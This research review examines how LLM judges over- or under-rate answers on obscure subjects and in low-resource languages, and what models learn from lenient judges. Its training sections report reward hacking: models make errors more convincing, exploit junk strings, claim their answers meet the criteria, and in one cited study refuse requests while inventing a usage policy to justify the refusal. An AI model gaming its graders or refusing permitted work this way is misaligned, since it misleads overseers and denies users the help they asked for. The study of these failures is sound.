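In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. The subject is obscure, and the researchers put together the rules themselves, loosely following one Canadian university's policy. A judge could therefore guess what such rules usually say but could not recall these ones. GPT-5.4 graded the answers to 43 questions using the policy passages that the chatbot had retrieved and three graded examples that showed how strict to be.

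Three people and the judge, GPT-5.4, gave each answer 0 to 2 points for correctness. The judge averaged 1.44 and the people 1.24. The three people's individual averages were 1.14, 1.28 and 1.30, so one harsh rater doesn't explain the gap. When asked only whether the retrieved text supported the answer, the judge and the people gave nearly the same average scores, 1.67 and 1.63. GPT-5.4 could compare an answer with the retrieved text, but was more generous than the people when it had to decide whether the answer was correct. One possible reason is that relevant evidence was sometimes missing. The search failed to retrieve the relevant passage for 4 of the 36 questions that the documents could answer, and an answer can closely match the wrong passage and still be incorrect.

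The judge was less generous to a better chatbot. When the researchers ran the same small model in a higher-quality configuration, the human average for correctness rose by 0.19 points, to 1.43, but the judge's average rose by only about 0.04, to 1.48 over three runs. The judge and the people gave exactly the same correctness score on 30 answers, up from 18. A judge that gives too much credit to wrong answers will produce this pattern, because the worse chatbot gives more wrong answers. A university that relied on the judge would think the cheaper configuration was nearly as good.

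Some judges also score more generously than others. In a wider comparison, GPT-5.4 gave the weakest chatbot an average of 1.17 for support and correctness combined, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gave it 0.96 and Qwen3.5 397B gave it 0.83.

### Why do judges err in different directions?

None of these experiments gave the same judge specialist and everyday questions under the same rubric, so none shows that specialist subject matter itself makes a judge more generous. Other differences between the tests could easily explain the direction of the errors.

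| Study | Judge | Answers graded | Reference shown | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 pairs | No | Dietitians and psychologists | 60–64% agreement, direction unknown |
| Karp and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 legal judgments | Yes | Exam committee | 51–77 points out of 100 too high |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 26 models | 15 essays | Yes | Three bar examiners | Main judges close on 12, between the examiners on 3 |
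| *Beyond Case Law* | GPT-4o | Short legal answers | Yes | Two of the authors | 88.3% agreement, about 10 points too low |
| Farinas and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 43 policy answers | Retrieved passages | Three raters | Kappa of 0.14, 0.2 points out of 2 too high |

Having a reference doesn't by itself determine whether a judge is too generous or too strict. GPT-4o had one in both tests, but it was far too generous in the Polish test and too strict in the Korean one. In the Korean test, the judge compared one short answer with another, so any difference was easy to see and counted against the answer. In the Polish exam, the reference covered only part of what the judge had to mark.

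The rubrics also differed greatly in how much room they left for generous marking. The Korean judge had two options and was told to fail anything incomplete. The Polish judge could award up to 30 points for legal provisions, but its rubric didn't describe a script that deserves 5 points or 25. Ratings made without a reference bunch near the top of the scale, and ratings made with one apparently can too when the scale is this loosely defined. The Thai regulation describes the standard for each range of marks, and the main judges' marks under it were close to the examiners' except where the regulation had a gap.

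The quality of the work could explain part of the contrast, but not all of it. Every Polish script was bad, while most of the Korean answers were good, and a judge that errs in both directions will overrate weak work and underrate strong work. The same judging behavior could therefore produce different results in the two cases. But the Korean judge accepted only about 3% of the answers that people had failed, and a judge with that error rate would almost never give comfortable passes to three failing scripts in a row.

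How generous a judge looks also depends on who the human graders are. A committee of experienced adjudicators graded the Polish scripts and two non-specialists graded the Korean answers, which would make the same judge look more generous in Poland. This effect can be large. On the Thai exam, replacing one qualified examiner with another makes most of the 26 judges look too strict instead of too generous on the disputed answers. This matters in practice because lay graders are the cheapest to hire. A developer who checked GPT-4 against Szymanski and colleagues' lay raters would have found 80% agreement, without learning that it disagreed with dietitians and psychologists more than a third of the time.

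## Do judges overrate answers in low-resource languages?

Some judges overrate bad answers in low-resource languages, but they may also underrate good ones, so their average score can be too high or too low. GPT-4 gave higher scores than native speakers of ten Indian languages did. Among newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Akan and Amharic text almost the same average score as native speakers did, and GPT-5.2 gave lower scores than native speakers of African languages did.

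### GPT-4 and native speakers

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's ratings with those of native speakers in English and eight other languages. Three people rated each of 7,373 texts from a writing tool built on GPT-4. They gave 0 to 2 points for how natural the language sounded, how good the content was and how well the text did its task.

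GPT-4 gave most texts the top mark. So did the people, but GPT-4 kept giving it when they disagreed or scored lower. In Portuguese and Chinese, the annotators disagreed in 26% of cases, and GPT-4 almost never gave less than 2 in those cases. This table shows agreement for some of the languages, measured by a weighted F1 score, where 1 is perfect:

| Language | Annotators with each other | GPT-4 with annotators |
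|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Czech | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The researchers concluded that the bias towards high scores was strongest in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. The evidence is weaker for resources than for script, because their example of a lower-resource language, Czech, is in the second-highest resource class, and the largest gap is for Japanese, which is in the highest. Most of the texts were good, so a judge that always gave the top mark would also have agreed with people most of the time. GPT-4 was also grading text generated by GPT-4, so a preference for its own output may explain some of the high scores.

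Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, ran a larger test with languages that have less data. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each of ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Telugu. In each language, ten questions were about local culture and ten about health and money. Thirty models answered, though not all of them in every language. Native speakers and GPT-4 then compared 21,690 pairs of answers and rated 2,880 single answers for language, quality and hallucination (made-up content). Three people judged each item, for a total of about 90,000 human judgments.

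GPT-4 typically scored single answers higher than the native speakers did. It missed hallucinations, and in the examples the researchers inspected, it was worse at spotting grammatical mistakes. Its agreement with people also depended heavily on the kind of question, as these Fleiss' kappas show:

| Task and questions | People with each other | GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers, other questions | 0.57 | 0.55 |
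| Comparing two answers, cultural questions | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Rating one answer, other questions | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Rating one answer, cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |

When native speakers rated single answers, they agreed with each other almost as well on cultural questions as on the others, but GPT-4's agreement with them fell from 0.37 to 0.24 on the cultural questions. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 lacked something the native speakers had, rather than that cultural questions are harder for everyone to grade.

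Agreement on single answers was particularly low for Bengali and Odia, but a shortage of data doesn't explain the whole pattern. Bengali and Telugu are both low-resource languages by a common definition, yet the model rankings based on these human and GPT-4 ratings had a correlation of 0.43 in Bengali and 0.91 in Telugu.

The study also offers one of the few direct observations about confident falsehoods. When the native speakers marked both answers in a pair as hallucinated, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time. After reviewing some of the ties, Watts and colleagues wrote that a confidently presented hallucination was more likely to mislead GPT-4. However, GPT-4 could pick a winner without judging its claims to be true, and it called fewer ties in general. The native speakers also searched online to check for hallucinations, which GPT-4 couldn't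 do, so the comparison doesn't show that they would be less gullible with the same evidence.

### Newer judges and African languages

Newer judges don't always overrate answers as much as GPT-4 does. In *WAXAL* (2026), a study of African speech data, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how well a small model's output preserved the meaning of a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Native speakers scored 99 of the same pairs of texts. Gemini's scores averaged 0.01 higher than theirs in Akan and 0.05 higher in Amharic.

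This result is encouraging, but a small average difference can hide errors that cancel out. Gemini's individual scores were off by 0.14 on average, and their correlation with the human scores was 0.71. Gemini also had a reference text, so the test doesn't show whether it would accept a false claim in either language without one.

*AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to grade language tutoring in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. On 100 samples, GPT-5.2 gave lower scores than native speakers did. The criteria covered the accuracy of the language and culture, but also whether the tutor followed the learner's request and gave a full explanation. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been stricter about teaching without catching more false statements.

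Small judges did much worse in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared how three native speakers and three open judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters rated 100 generated texts from 1 to 5. The native speakers' averages ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the judges' ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89. The judges' scores for whether the Bashkir was correct did not correlate significantly with the native speakers'.

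The native speakers agreed with each other reasonably well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 to 0.77), so unreliable human ratings don't fully explain the judges' failure. The judges seem to have overrated the worst texts and underrated the best. A developer who looked only at the overall average might not have noticed either error.

### Do judges raise every score or push scores towards the middle?

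Researchers can test whether judges overrate answers in low-resource languages by giving a judge the same answers in several languages, without finding native speakers of each one. The content is the same, so any consistent difference in scores comes from the language or the translation.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used professionally translated questions and answers in 23 languages. Four prompted judges scored the answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models (models trained to output a score for use in training) scored them on their own scales. The prompted judges' average scores differed by up to about half a point between languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom.

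Reward models tended to give higher average scores to answers in languages with a smaller share of web text (a correlation of −0.81). Two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and a reasoning version of Qwen3 32B, showed the same pattern. On one set of questions, Qwen3's average scores for the highest- and lowest-scoring languages differed by 1.28 points.

Comparing two answers in the same language doesn't reveal this bias, because both scores rise together. The reward models often picked the better answer more than 90% of the time in every language. But when the researchers set one pass mark for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed between them by up to 43 percentage points.

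These results can't show that the judges overrated the Hindi answers, because the judges may have underrated the English ones. Only a comparison with human ratings could settle that. Most of the languages also have plenty of text by world standards. Arabic, which was among the most generously scored, is in the highest resource class.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge is more generous when it is less certain. They measured how improbable a model found each answer by adding up the negative log-probabilities of all its tokens, and languages with higher totals received higher scores. This is the opposite of what the studies of fluency might lead you to expect, since they found that judges favour predictable text. Within a single language, however, the less probable chat answers tended to get lower scores, as in those studies. **A judge can therefore prefer predictable answers within each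 language and still be most generous in the languages it finds least predictable.**

The language still helped to predict the score after the researchers controlled for uncertainty, so uncertainty didn't account for all of the difference. A judge may also deduct fewer points because it misses an answer's flaws. That would fit with GPT-4 missing grammatical mistakes in Indian languages, but it wouldn't explain why a judge gives a good answer a low score.

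*MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) found, in a test covering 122 languages, that judges scored bad answers higher and good answers lower as the amount of data for a language fell. Each good answer was a reading comprehension exercise written by people, and each bad one combined a passage, a question and answer choices from different exercises.

The open judge Prometheus 2 sometimes invented flaws or strengths when it scored exercises in low-resource languages. It gave a good exercise 5 points in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it called the question "disconnected from the passage". It gave a scrambled exercise 1 point in English but 5 in Amharic, where it praised the way the passage supported the question.

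Son and colleagues measured the loss with an index. For each language, they took the difference between a judge's average scores for good and bad exercises and divided it by the largest such difference in any language. The index is the average of these ratios over all languages, so a judge that separates good from bad equally well everywhere scores 1. Proprietary judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models generally did not exceed 0.6.

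The index can't detect a judge that adds half a point to everything in Hindi, because d stays the same. Zhou and colleagues' averages, in turn, can't separate generosity towards bad answers from generosity towards good ones. A simple formula combines the two effects. Suppose an answer deserves a score of q, and the judge gives it

m + k(q − m) + b

where m is the middle of the scale, k is a number between 0 and 1 that pulls scores towards the middle, and b is a bonus for the language. The judge then overrates the answer by

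(1 − k)(m − q) + b

As an illustration, on a scale of 1 to 5 with k at 0.5 and no bonus, an answer that deserves 1 gets 2 and one that deserves 5 gets 4. With a bonus of half a point, the judge overrates every answer that deserves less than 4. Whether it overrates answers on average therefore depends on how good they are. Models tend to write worse answers in low-resource languages, so a judge that pulls scores towards the middle will usually overrate them on average, even without a bonus.

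Weak writing can also make answers easier to judge. On MM-EVAL's mathematics questions, the judges did better in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Son and colleagues think this is because the model that wrote the solutions made convincing mistakes in high-resource languages and more obvious ones in low-resource languages. If so, judges could have more trouble with low-resource languages as models learn to write them fluently, unless the judges also improve.

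### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether judges give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. Five models judged answers to five kinds of task, covering 25 languages. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate grader. Their abstract gives an average kappa of about 0.3, but the figures in their results table average 0.24 for right-or-wrong verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

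These figures measure the judges' consistency but not their leniency, because every answer in the test was the dataset's own correct answer. A judge that marked everything correct would have had perfect accuracy. The test can show wrong rejections, and there were many in mathematics, where GPT-4o rejected 15% of the correct answers and Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, rejected 44%.

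The kappas are easy to misread even as measures of consistency. On one set of reading questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, while GPT-4o accepted 92.0% and had a kappa of 0.37. These figures imply that GPT-3.5's verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time and GPT-4o's about 91%. GPT-3.5 was more consistent but had a lower kappa, because kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, and two graders who accept nearly everything will mostly agree by chance.

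Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, used right and wrong answers in equal numbers and reported accuracy alongside kappa. These are the results for two of their datasets, XCOPA (cause and effect, in languages that include Quechua and Haitian Creole) and XStoryCloze (story endings):

| Judge | XCOPA: accuracy | XCOPA: kappa | XStoryCloze: accuracy | XStoryCloze: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
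| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6% | 0.40 | 74.5% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.12 | 71.6% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.8% | 0.18 | 94.6% | 0.29 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.5% | 0.18 | 92.5% | 0.44 |

On XCOPA, Qwen had the highest kappa even though its accuracy wasn't much better than guessing. It was often wrong in several languages at once. Taking a majority vote across languages lowered its accuracy to 49.0%, so agreement across most languages doesn't make a verdict reliable.

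The stronger judges are probably more consistent than their kappas suggest. GPT-4.1 made errors on 5.4% of the XStoryCloze items, so its verdicts in two languages can differ on at most 10.8% of them on average. If every language had the same balanced set of right and wrong answers, its kappa would have to be at least 0.78, but the reported figure is 0.29. That figure would make sense if the researchers calculated kappa on whether each verdict was right. Two graders who are each right 95% of the time would both be right on most items by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement.

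Fu and Lu then showed judges their own conflicting verdicts and reasons in several languages and asked them to reconsider. Claude's accuracy on XCOPA rose from 85.5% to 88.6%. With Qwen, consistency kept rising over five rounds, but accuracy peaked after three and then fell, so a developer who used consistency to decide when to stop would have lost accuracy.

### How often do researchers check?

Many researchers use LLM judges in languages where nobody has compared the judges' ratings with human ratings. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* searched a large archive of language technology papers as it stood in November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, 49 also matched a search for multilingual or low-resource work, and 33 of those used a model to grade outputs.

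Eight of the 33 papers reported no check of the judge, and three of those graded answers in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text, and another used three models to grade answers in Yoruba. Two more papers checked only whether the judge was consistent, which can't show whether its grades were correct.

The other 23 papers compared the judge with human or known correct labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages where the comparison was most needed. One presented a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. A judge could pass that check and still add half a point to every score in another language.

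The survey probably gives a fair picture of that archive but not of the whole field, because it searched only titles and abstracts and left out papers published elsewhere. It found no work on Indigenous American or Pacific languages, and the comparisons with native speakers described here don't cover them either, so a result for Hindi or Amharic may not hold for Quechua.

### Is the problem the language, local knowledge or English instructions?

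A judge can score an answer wrongly because it understands the language poorly. Hada and colleagues tested this by shuffling 10% of the words in each text and checking whether GPT-4 lowered its score for natural-sounding language. For documents written from a short prompt, it never did so in Chinese or Japanese. Moving words around a whole text should damage it in any language, even though, as the researchers point out, these two have flexible word order. The small judges' failure to assess Bashkir probably also comes from a weak command of the language.

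A judge can also read a language well without knowing the subject. One of the questions in PARIKSHA asks why, in Telugu tradition, a girl's parents pay for the birth of her first child. A judge could understand every word of an answer without knowing whether it is true. This is another long-tail knowledge problem, and better Telugu wouldn't necessarily help. GPT-4's agreement was lower on cultural questions than on health and money questions in the same languages, which suggests that local knowledge matters separately from language ability.

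English instructions are a third possible cause. Hada and colleagues wrote all their grading prompts in English, because earlier work had found that models did worse with instructions in other languages. Fu and Liu did the same. A standard written in English may not fit what native speakers consider natural or complete. But Zhou and colleagues translated the instructions into each of the 23 languages and still found large differences in scores. Their reward models received no instructions and showed a similar pattern, so English instructions can't be the only cause.

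None of these studies tests judges on answers in a low-resource language with an English reference, where the judge has to translate as well as compare. Strong judges seem to do fairly well when the reference is in the same language as the answer. Gemini had such references in Akan and Amharic, and the leading judges on the Thai bar exam had the official answers and graded undisputed essays much as the examiners did.

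Researchers could separate the three causes by testing a judge on true and false claims about a Telugu custom. They would present each claim in Telugu and in English, with the instructions in each language for both versions. If the judge accepts the false claims in both languages, it probably lacks knowledge of the custom. If it accepts them only in Telugu, it probably reads Telugu badly. If its verdicts change when only the instructions change language, translating the instructions could fix part of the problem. The researchers would also need claims about familiar facts, such as the capital of France, to check whether the judge rates all claims higher in Telugu.

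## What does a model learn from a judge that accepts convincing errors?

A model can learn from such a judge to make its errors more convincing without getting more answers right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts in school mathematics, with no reference answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. There is less evidence on obscure facts, and it is less dramatic. Training with a reward that overrates unfamiliar subjects still improved a model's accuracy somewhat, but much less than training with a more cautious reward.

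### How a verdict becomes a training signal

A model can learn from a judge's verdicts in three ways. In each, a model answers a question several times and the judge grades the answers.

**Preference pairs.** The developer pairs an answer the judge accepted with one it rejected, and trains the model to favour the accepted one. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises this quantity for each pair:

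−log σ(β log[π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)])

Here y₊ is the accepted answer and y₋ the rejected one, π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a constant and σ is an S-shaped curve. The formula has no term for truth, so if the judge accepts "Olomouc" as a botanist's birthplace and rejects "I don't know", the model learns to prefer "Olomouc", whether or not it is right. If both answers are wrong, the model learns to favor whatever made the judge accept one over the other.

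A developer can train a reward model to predict the judge's preferences, then use the reward model's scores to train the original model. Because the reward model generalises, accepting one false answer can also harm training on other questions. If the judge often accepts detailed, false biographies of little-known people, the reward model may learn to give high scores to any detailed biography of a little-known person.

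**Direct reward.** In reinforcement learning, the judge's score is itself the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A common method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in a group of answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted answer has an advantage of about 0.5. A false accept therefore has the most influence when the judge rejects nearly everything else. If the judge accepts all eight, the model learns nothing from the group, so a judge that accepts every answer about an obscure subject teaches the model nothing about it. A judge does harm when it accepts some wrong answers and rejects others because of how they sound.

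Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) tested which of a judge's errors a model learns to exploit. Their judges graded mathematics with reference answers, but some still accepted junk such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers planted 14 kinds of junk in a small model's training data, so that it would sometimes produce them, and then trained it with GRPO. Junk took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard questions and in none on easy ones. In all 12, the first kind to take hold was the one with the highest product of how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's FAR alone predicted the first kind in only 6 of the 12.

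A judge's worst error may therefore do little harm if the model rarely makes the mistake that the judge accepts. Accepting guesses about obscure subjects could do more harm, since models produce plenty of them without anyone planting them. But this extrapolates from junk strings in mathematics, and a plausible but wrong birthplace is a different kind of error from a stray bracket.

### What happened when a model trained on its own verdicts?

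Zhou used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered each training question four times and judged its own answers. Zhou then trained it with DPO on the resulting preference pairs and checked its accuracy against an answer key that the model had no access to. On 1,319 test questions, accuracy was 20.9% before training and 20.2% after.

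The new errors also misled judges that had played no part in the training. These are the shares of wrong answers that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel: Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

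The panel had already accepted 44% of wrong answers before any training, so most of the 55% it accepted afterward came from errors that the three judges already shared. But the table shows the run with the smallest effect, and the panel's average after training was 65% over three runs. Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers to 73%, and Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85%.

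Two checks help identify the cause of the inflated pass rate. Zhou kept the original judge fixed and showed it wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted more of the later ones, so the answers themselves had changed. The later answers were shorter on average and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong. Zhou also repeated the training with a reward for matching the correct answer exactly. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. With the judge's verdict as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points in the same comparison and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's errors rather than from DPO itself.

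But when Zhou used Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in only three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

In open-ended tasks, models have similarly learned to assert that an answer is good instead of improving it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the grading criteria even when the requested derivation was missing. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declare the refusal appropriate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither result concerns obscure knowledge, but an invented policy resembles an invented citation in that the judge accepts it as support without checking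 it.

### Why more wrong answers leave more room for inflation

A judge's pass rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. This follows from the overstatement formula in the opening section, because the FAR can't be higher than 100% and wrong rejections only lower the pass rate. For example, if 20% of answers are right, a judge that passes everything overstates accuracy by 80 points.

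What Zhou's experiments add is how close training can come to that limit.

| Test | True accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Harder version of GSM8K, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

A judge has more room to overstate a model's accuracy on obscure subjects, where more of the model's claims are false. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% for the most-mentioned people to 16% for the least-mentioned, so a judge could overstate it by at most 20 points for the first group and 84 for the second. A strict judge would stay far below these limits.

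The headline result may not apply to obscure facts. Zhou deliberately made the model inaccurate by telling it to return a short answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. The same model could solve 93% of the problems when it worked them out, so the judge had the ability to catch the errors but didn't use it. With an obscure birthplace, the model and the judge may both lack the fact.

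On TruthfulQA, the one factual test, the judge slightly understated the model's accuracy. But this doesn't settle the question either, because TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions and the model was already right about nine times in ten. A useful test would repeat the training on questions about little-known people that have verified answers and that the model usually gets wrong.

### Does it help if the judge answers first?

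On GSM8K, Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself before grading, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept only a match. With this change, the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer throughout.

This test had only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% means the judge accepted roughly one of them. A larger test found similarly low rates. When the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the model's answers, it accepted 1.2% of the model's wrong answers from before training and 1.0% of those from after. The inflation did not appear when these verdicts were used as the reward.

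The method works because a wrong answer can pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The FAR therefore can't exceed the judge's own error rate, which was 7% on these problems. When Zhou merely told the judge to solve the problem, the FAR was 71.9%, so far above that limit that the answer in front of the judge must have influenced it.

**The guarantee is nearly worthless for an obscure fact, because the judge's own error rate may be close to 100%.** The FAR might still be low in practice, because two models guessing a botanist's birthplace will often name different towns, although they may both choose the largest town in the region. The bigger problem is that the judge would reject correct answers whenever its own guess was wrong. GPT-4o graded finance questions poorly when it used its own wrong answers as the reference, which suggests this risk.

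Zhou found a similar limit with computer programs. Judges picked the best of 16 programs for each problem, and Zhou measured how far the judges' pass rate for the chosen programs exceeded the share that worked. Having the judge answer first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. It increased the gap from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

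### Reward models and unfamiliar subjects

The most direct evidence about training and rare knowledge comes from an older paper, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). Kang, Wallace and colleagues proposed that a model answers questions beyond its knowledge with a default response, which is whatever worked best on average for the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning (the training that follows the initial training on large amounts of text).

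In one experiment, researchers trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct, using two versions of the training data. In both versions, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in the first version and all wrong in the second. As new questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first version increasingly predicted "correct" and the other increasingly predicted "incorrect", regardless of whether the answers were right. So a reward model's training labels can produce or prevent leniency about unfamiliar subjects.

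Kang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries of books and films. They compared two reward models, both trained on texts that an automatic checker had scored against external sources, giving 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. The "standard" reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5. Some of these contained true facts that Llama 2 couldn't verify, which taught the reward model that unfamiliar claims earn high scores. The "conservative" reward model learned from Llama 2's own texts, which were mostly wrong where Llama 2 lacked knowledge, so texts on unfamiliar subjects got low scores.

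| Share of facts that were true | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The standard reward model greatly overrated texts about unfamiliar subjects, and the conservative one did not. The model trained with the conservative rewards wrote far fewer false facts at every level of familiarity, and about as many true ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the model with ordinary fine-tuning invented a furry yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative rewards wrote a single sentence about short films featuring puppets, in which only "short films" was wrong.

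Even the standard reward model improved accuracy, however, so its overestimates reduced the benefit of training but did not reverse it. The labels were also fairly reliable because the checker could consult sources. A reference-free judge that wrongly accepts claims about obscure people would also introduce false labels, which should make the reward model even more lenient, but Kang and colleagues didn't test this. They also measured unfamiliarity by how many false facts Llama 2 wrote about a subject before fine-tuning, which is related to rarity but not the same.

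### What have newer factuality rewards added?

A later paper, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), compares three rewards for training Qwen3 8B. One was an LLM judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The other two checked facts. VeriScore split each answer into claims and measured how many had support in web pages. The researchers' own reward was 1 if a model found no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise.

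| Reward | Biographies: false claims | PopQA: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.2% | 71.2% |
| Judge's quality rating | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 43.6% |
| No contradiction found | 45.8% | 26.8% |

PopQA includes many little-known subjects, so it comes close to a direct test. Training with the quality judge increased false claims in biographies by about 4 points and reduced wrong answers on PopQA by about 2. These small changes in opposite directions suggest that a general judge mostly fails to teach accuracy, rather than teaching many new falsehoods. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1, while detail counted for much more.

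The best reward can also miss errors about obscure subjects. An answer passes if nothing contradicts it, so a false claim about somebody with no web pages will usually pass. The researchers avoided this during training by discarding questions with fewer than three retrieved documents. The PopQA result therefore shows that caution learned on well-documented questions can carry over to less familiar ones, but not that the reward can grade the most obscure claims.

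Models can also exploit a reward that checks facts accurately. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from early experiments, in which a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. The answer described him as an immigration attorney, stated that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Every fact could pass the check, but the answer had moved from an obscure person to a familiar subject. To address this, the researchers added a judge's comparison with the original model's answer to the reward. Precision (the share of claims with support) averaged 68% over six benchmarks, up from 45%, and a separate judge preferred the new answers 54% of the time. With precision alone as the reward, precision was 70%, but the judge preferred the new answers only 44% of the time.

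Another approach is to make a reward model cautious where it is unsure, much as Kang and colleagues did. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. This would help with obscure claims only if the reward model's uncertainty rose when it lacked the facts. It may not, since the small judges in Yu and colleagues' relevance test were over 95% sure of their verdicts whether they were right or wrong.

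Rewards based on detailed rubrics don't remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training made answers more complete but less factually correct, and that stronger graders reduced false credit but didn't eliminate it. That result concerns answers in general, but added material is most likely to be invented when the subject is obscure.

### When does guessing pay better than "I don't know"?

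A false accept also changes how often a model should guess to maximize its reward. Kang and colleagues showed this with trivia questions, where a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one −3. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more if "I don't know" also earned −3, and abstained more if it earned 0.

Suppose that a judge decides what counts as right under the second scheme. If it accepts a share s of the model's guesses, the average reward for guessing is

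2s − 3(1 − s)

which is positive when s is above 60%. With a perfect judge, guessing therefore pays only if the model has more than a 60% chance of being right. If the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers and all right ones, guessing pays above a 33% chance. Once the FAR exceeds 60%, guessing always pays, even when the model has no idea. This is an illustration rather than an experimental result, but it shows how a lenient judge can undo a reward designed to encourage honesty.

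A reward that gives nothing for abstaining can have the same effect, even if the judge never accepts a wrong answer. In *TruthRL* (2025), a right-or-wrong reward drove abstention almost to zero, while a reward that ranked abstaining above a wrong answer preserved it. The reward used by Chen, Asai and colleagues also accepted "I don't know", and their model learned to abstain on 55% of PopQA questions. When it answered, it was right 40% of the time, up from 22%.

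This may explain why Badhe and colleagues describe the opposite danger, that training on human feedback teaches models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions. Either outcome is possible, depending on how the judge treats guesses and what reward the model receives for admitting ignorance.

### Do rewards for confidence make models overconfident?

Training on rewards can make models overconfident, and some reward models favour responses that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached a high or a low confidence score to otherwise identical responses. The reward models consistently preferred the high score, even on responses that people or other graders had rejected. Models trained with reinforcement learning or DPO also mostly rated their own confidence as high, while the same models before that training used more of the scale.

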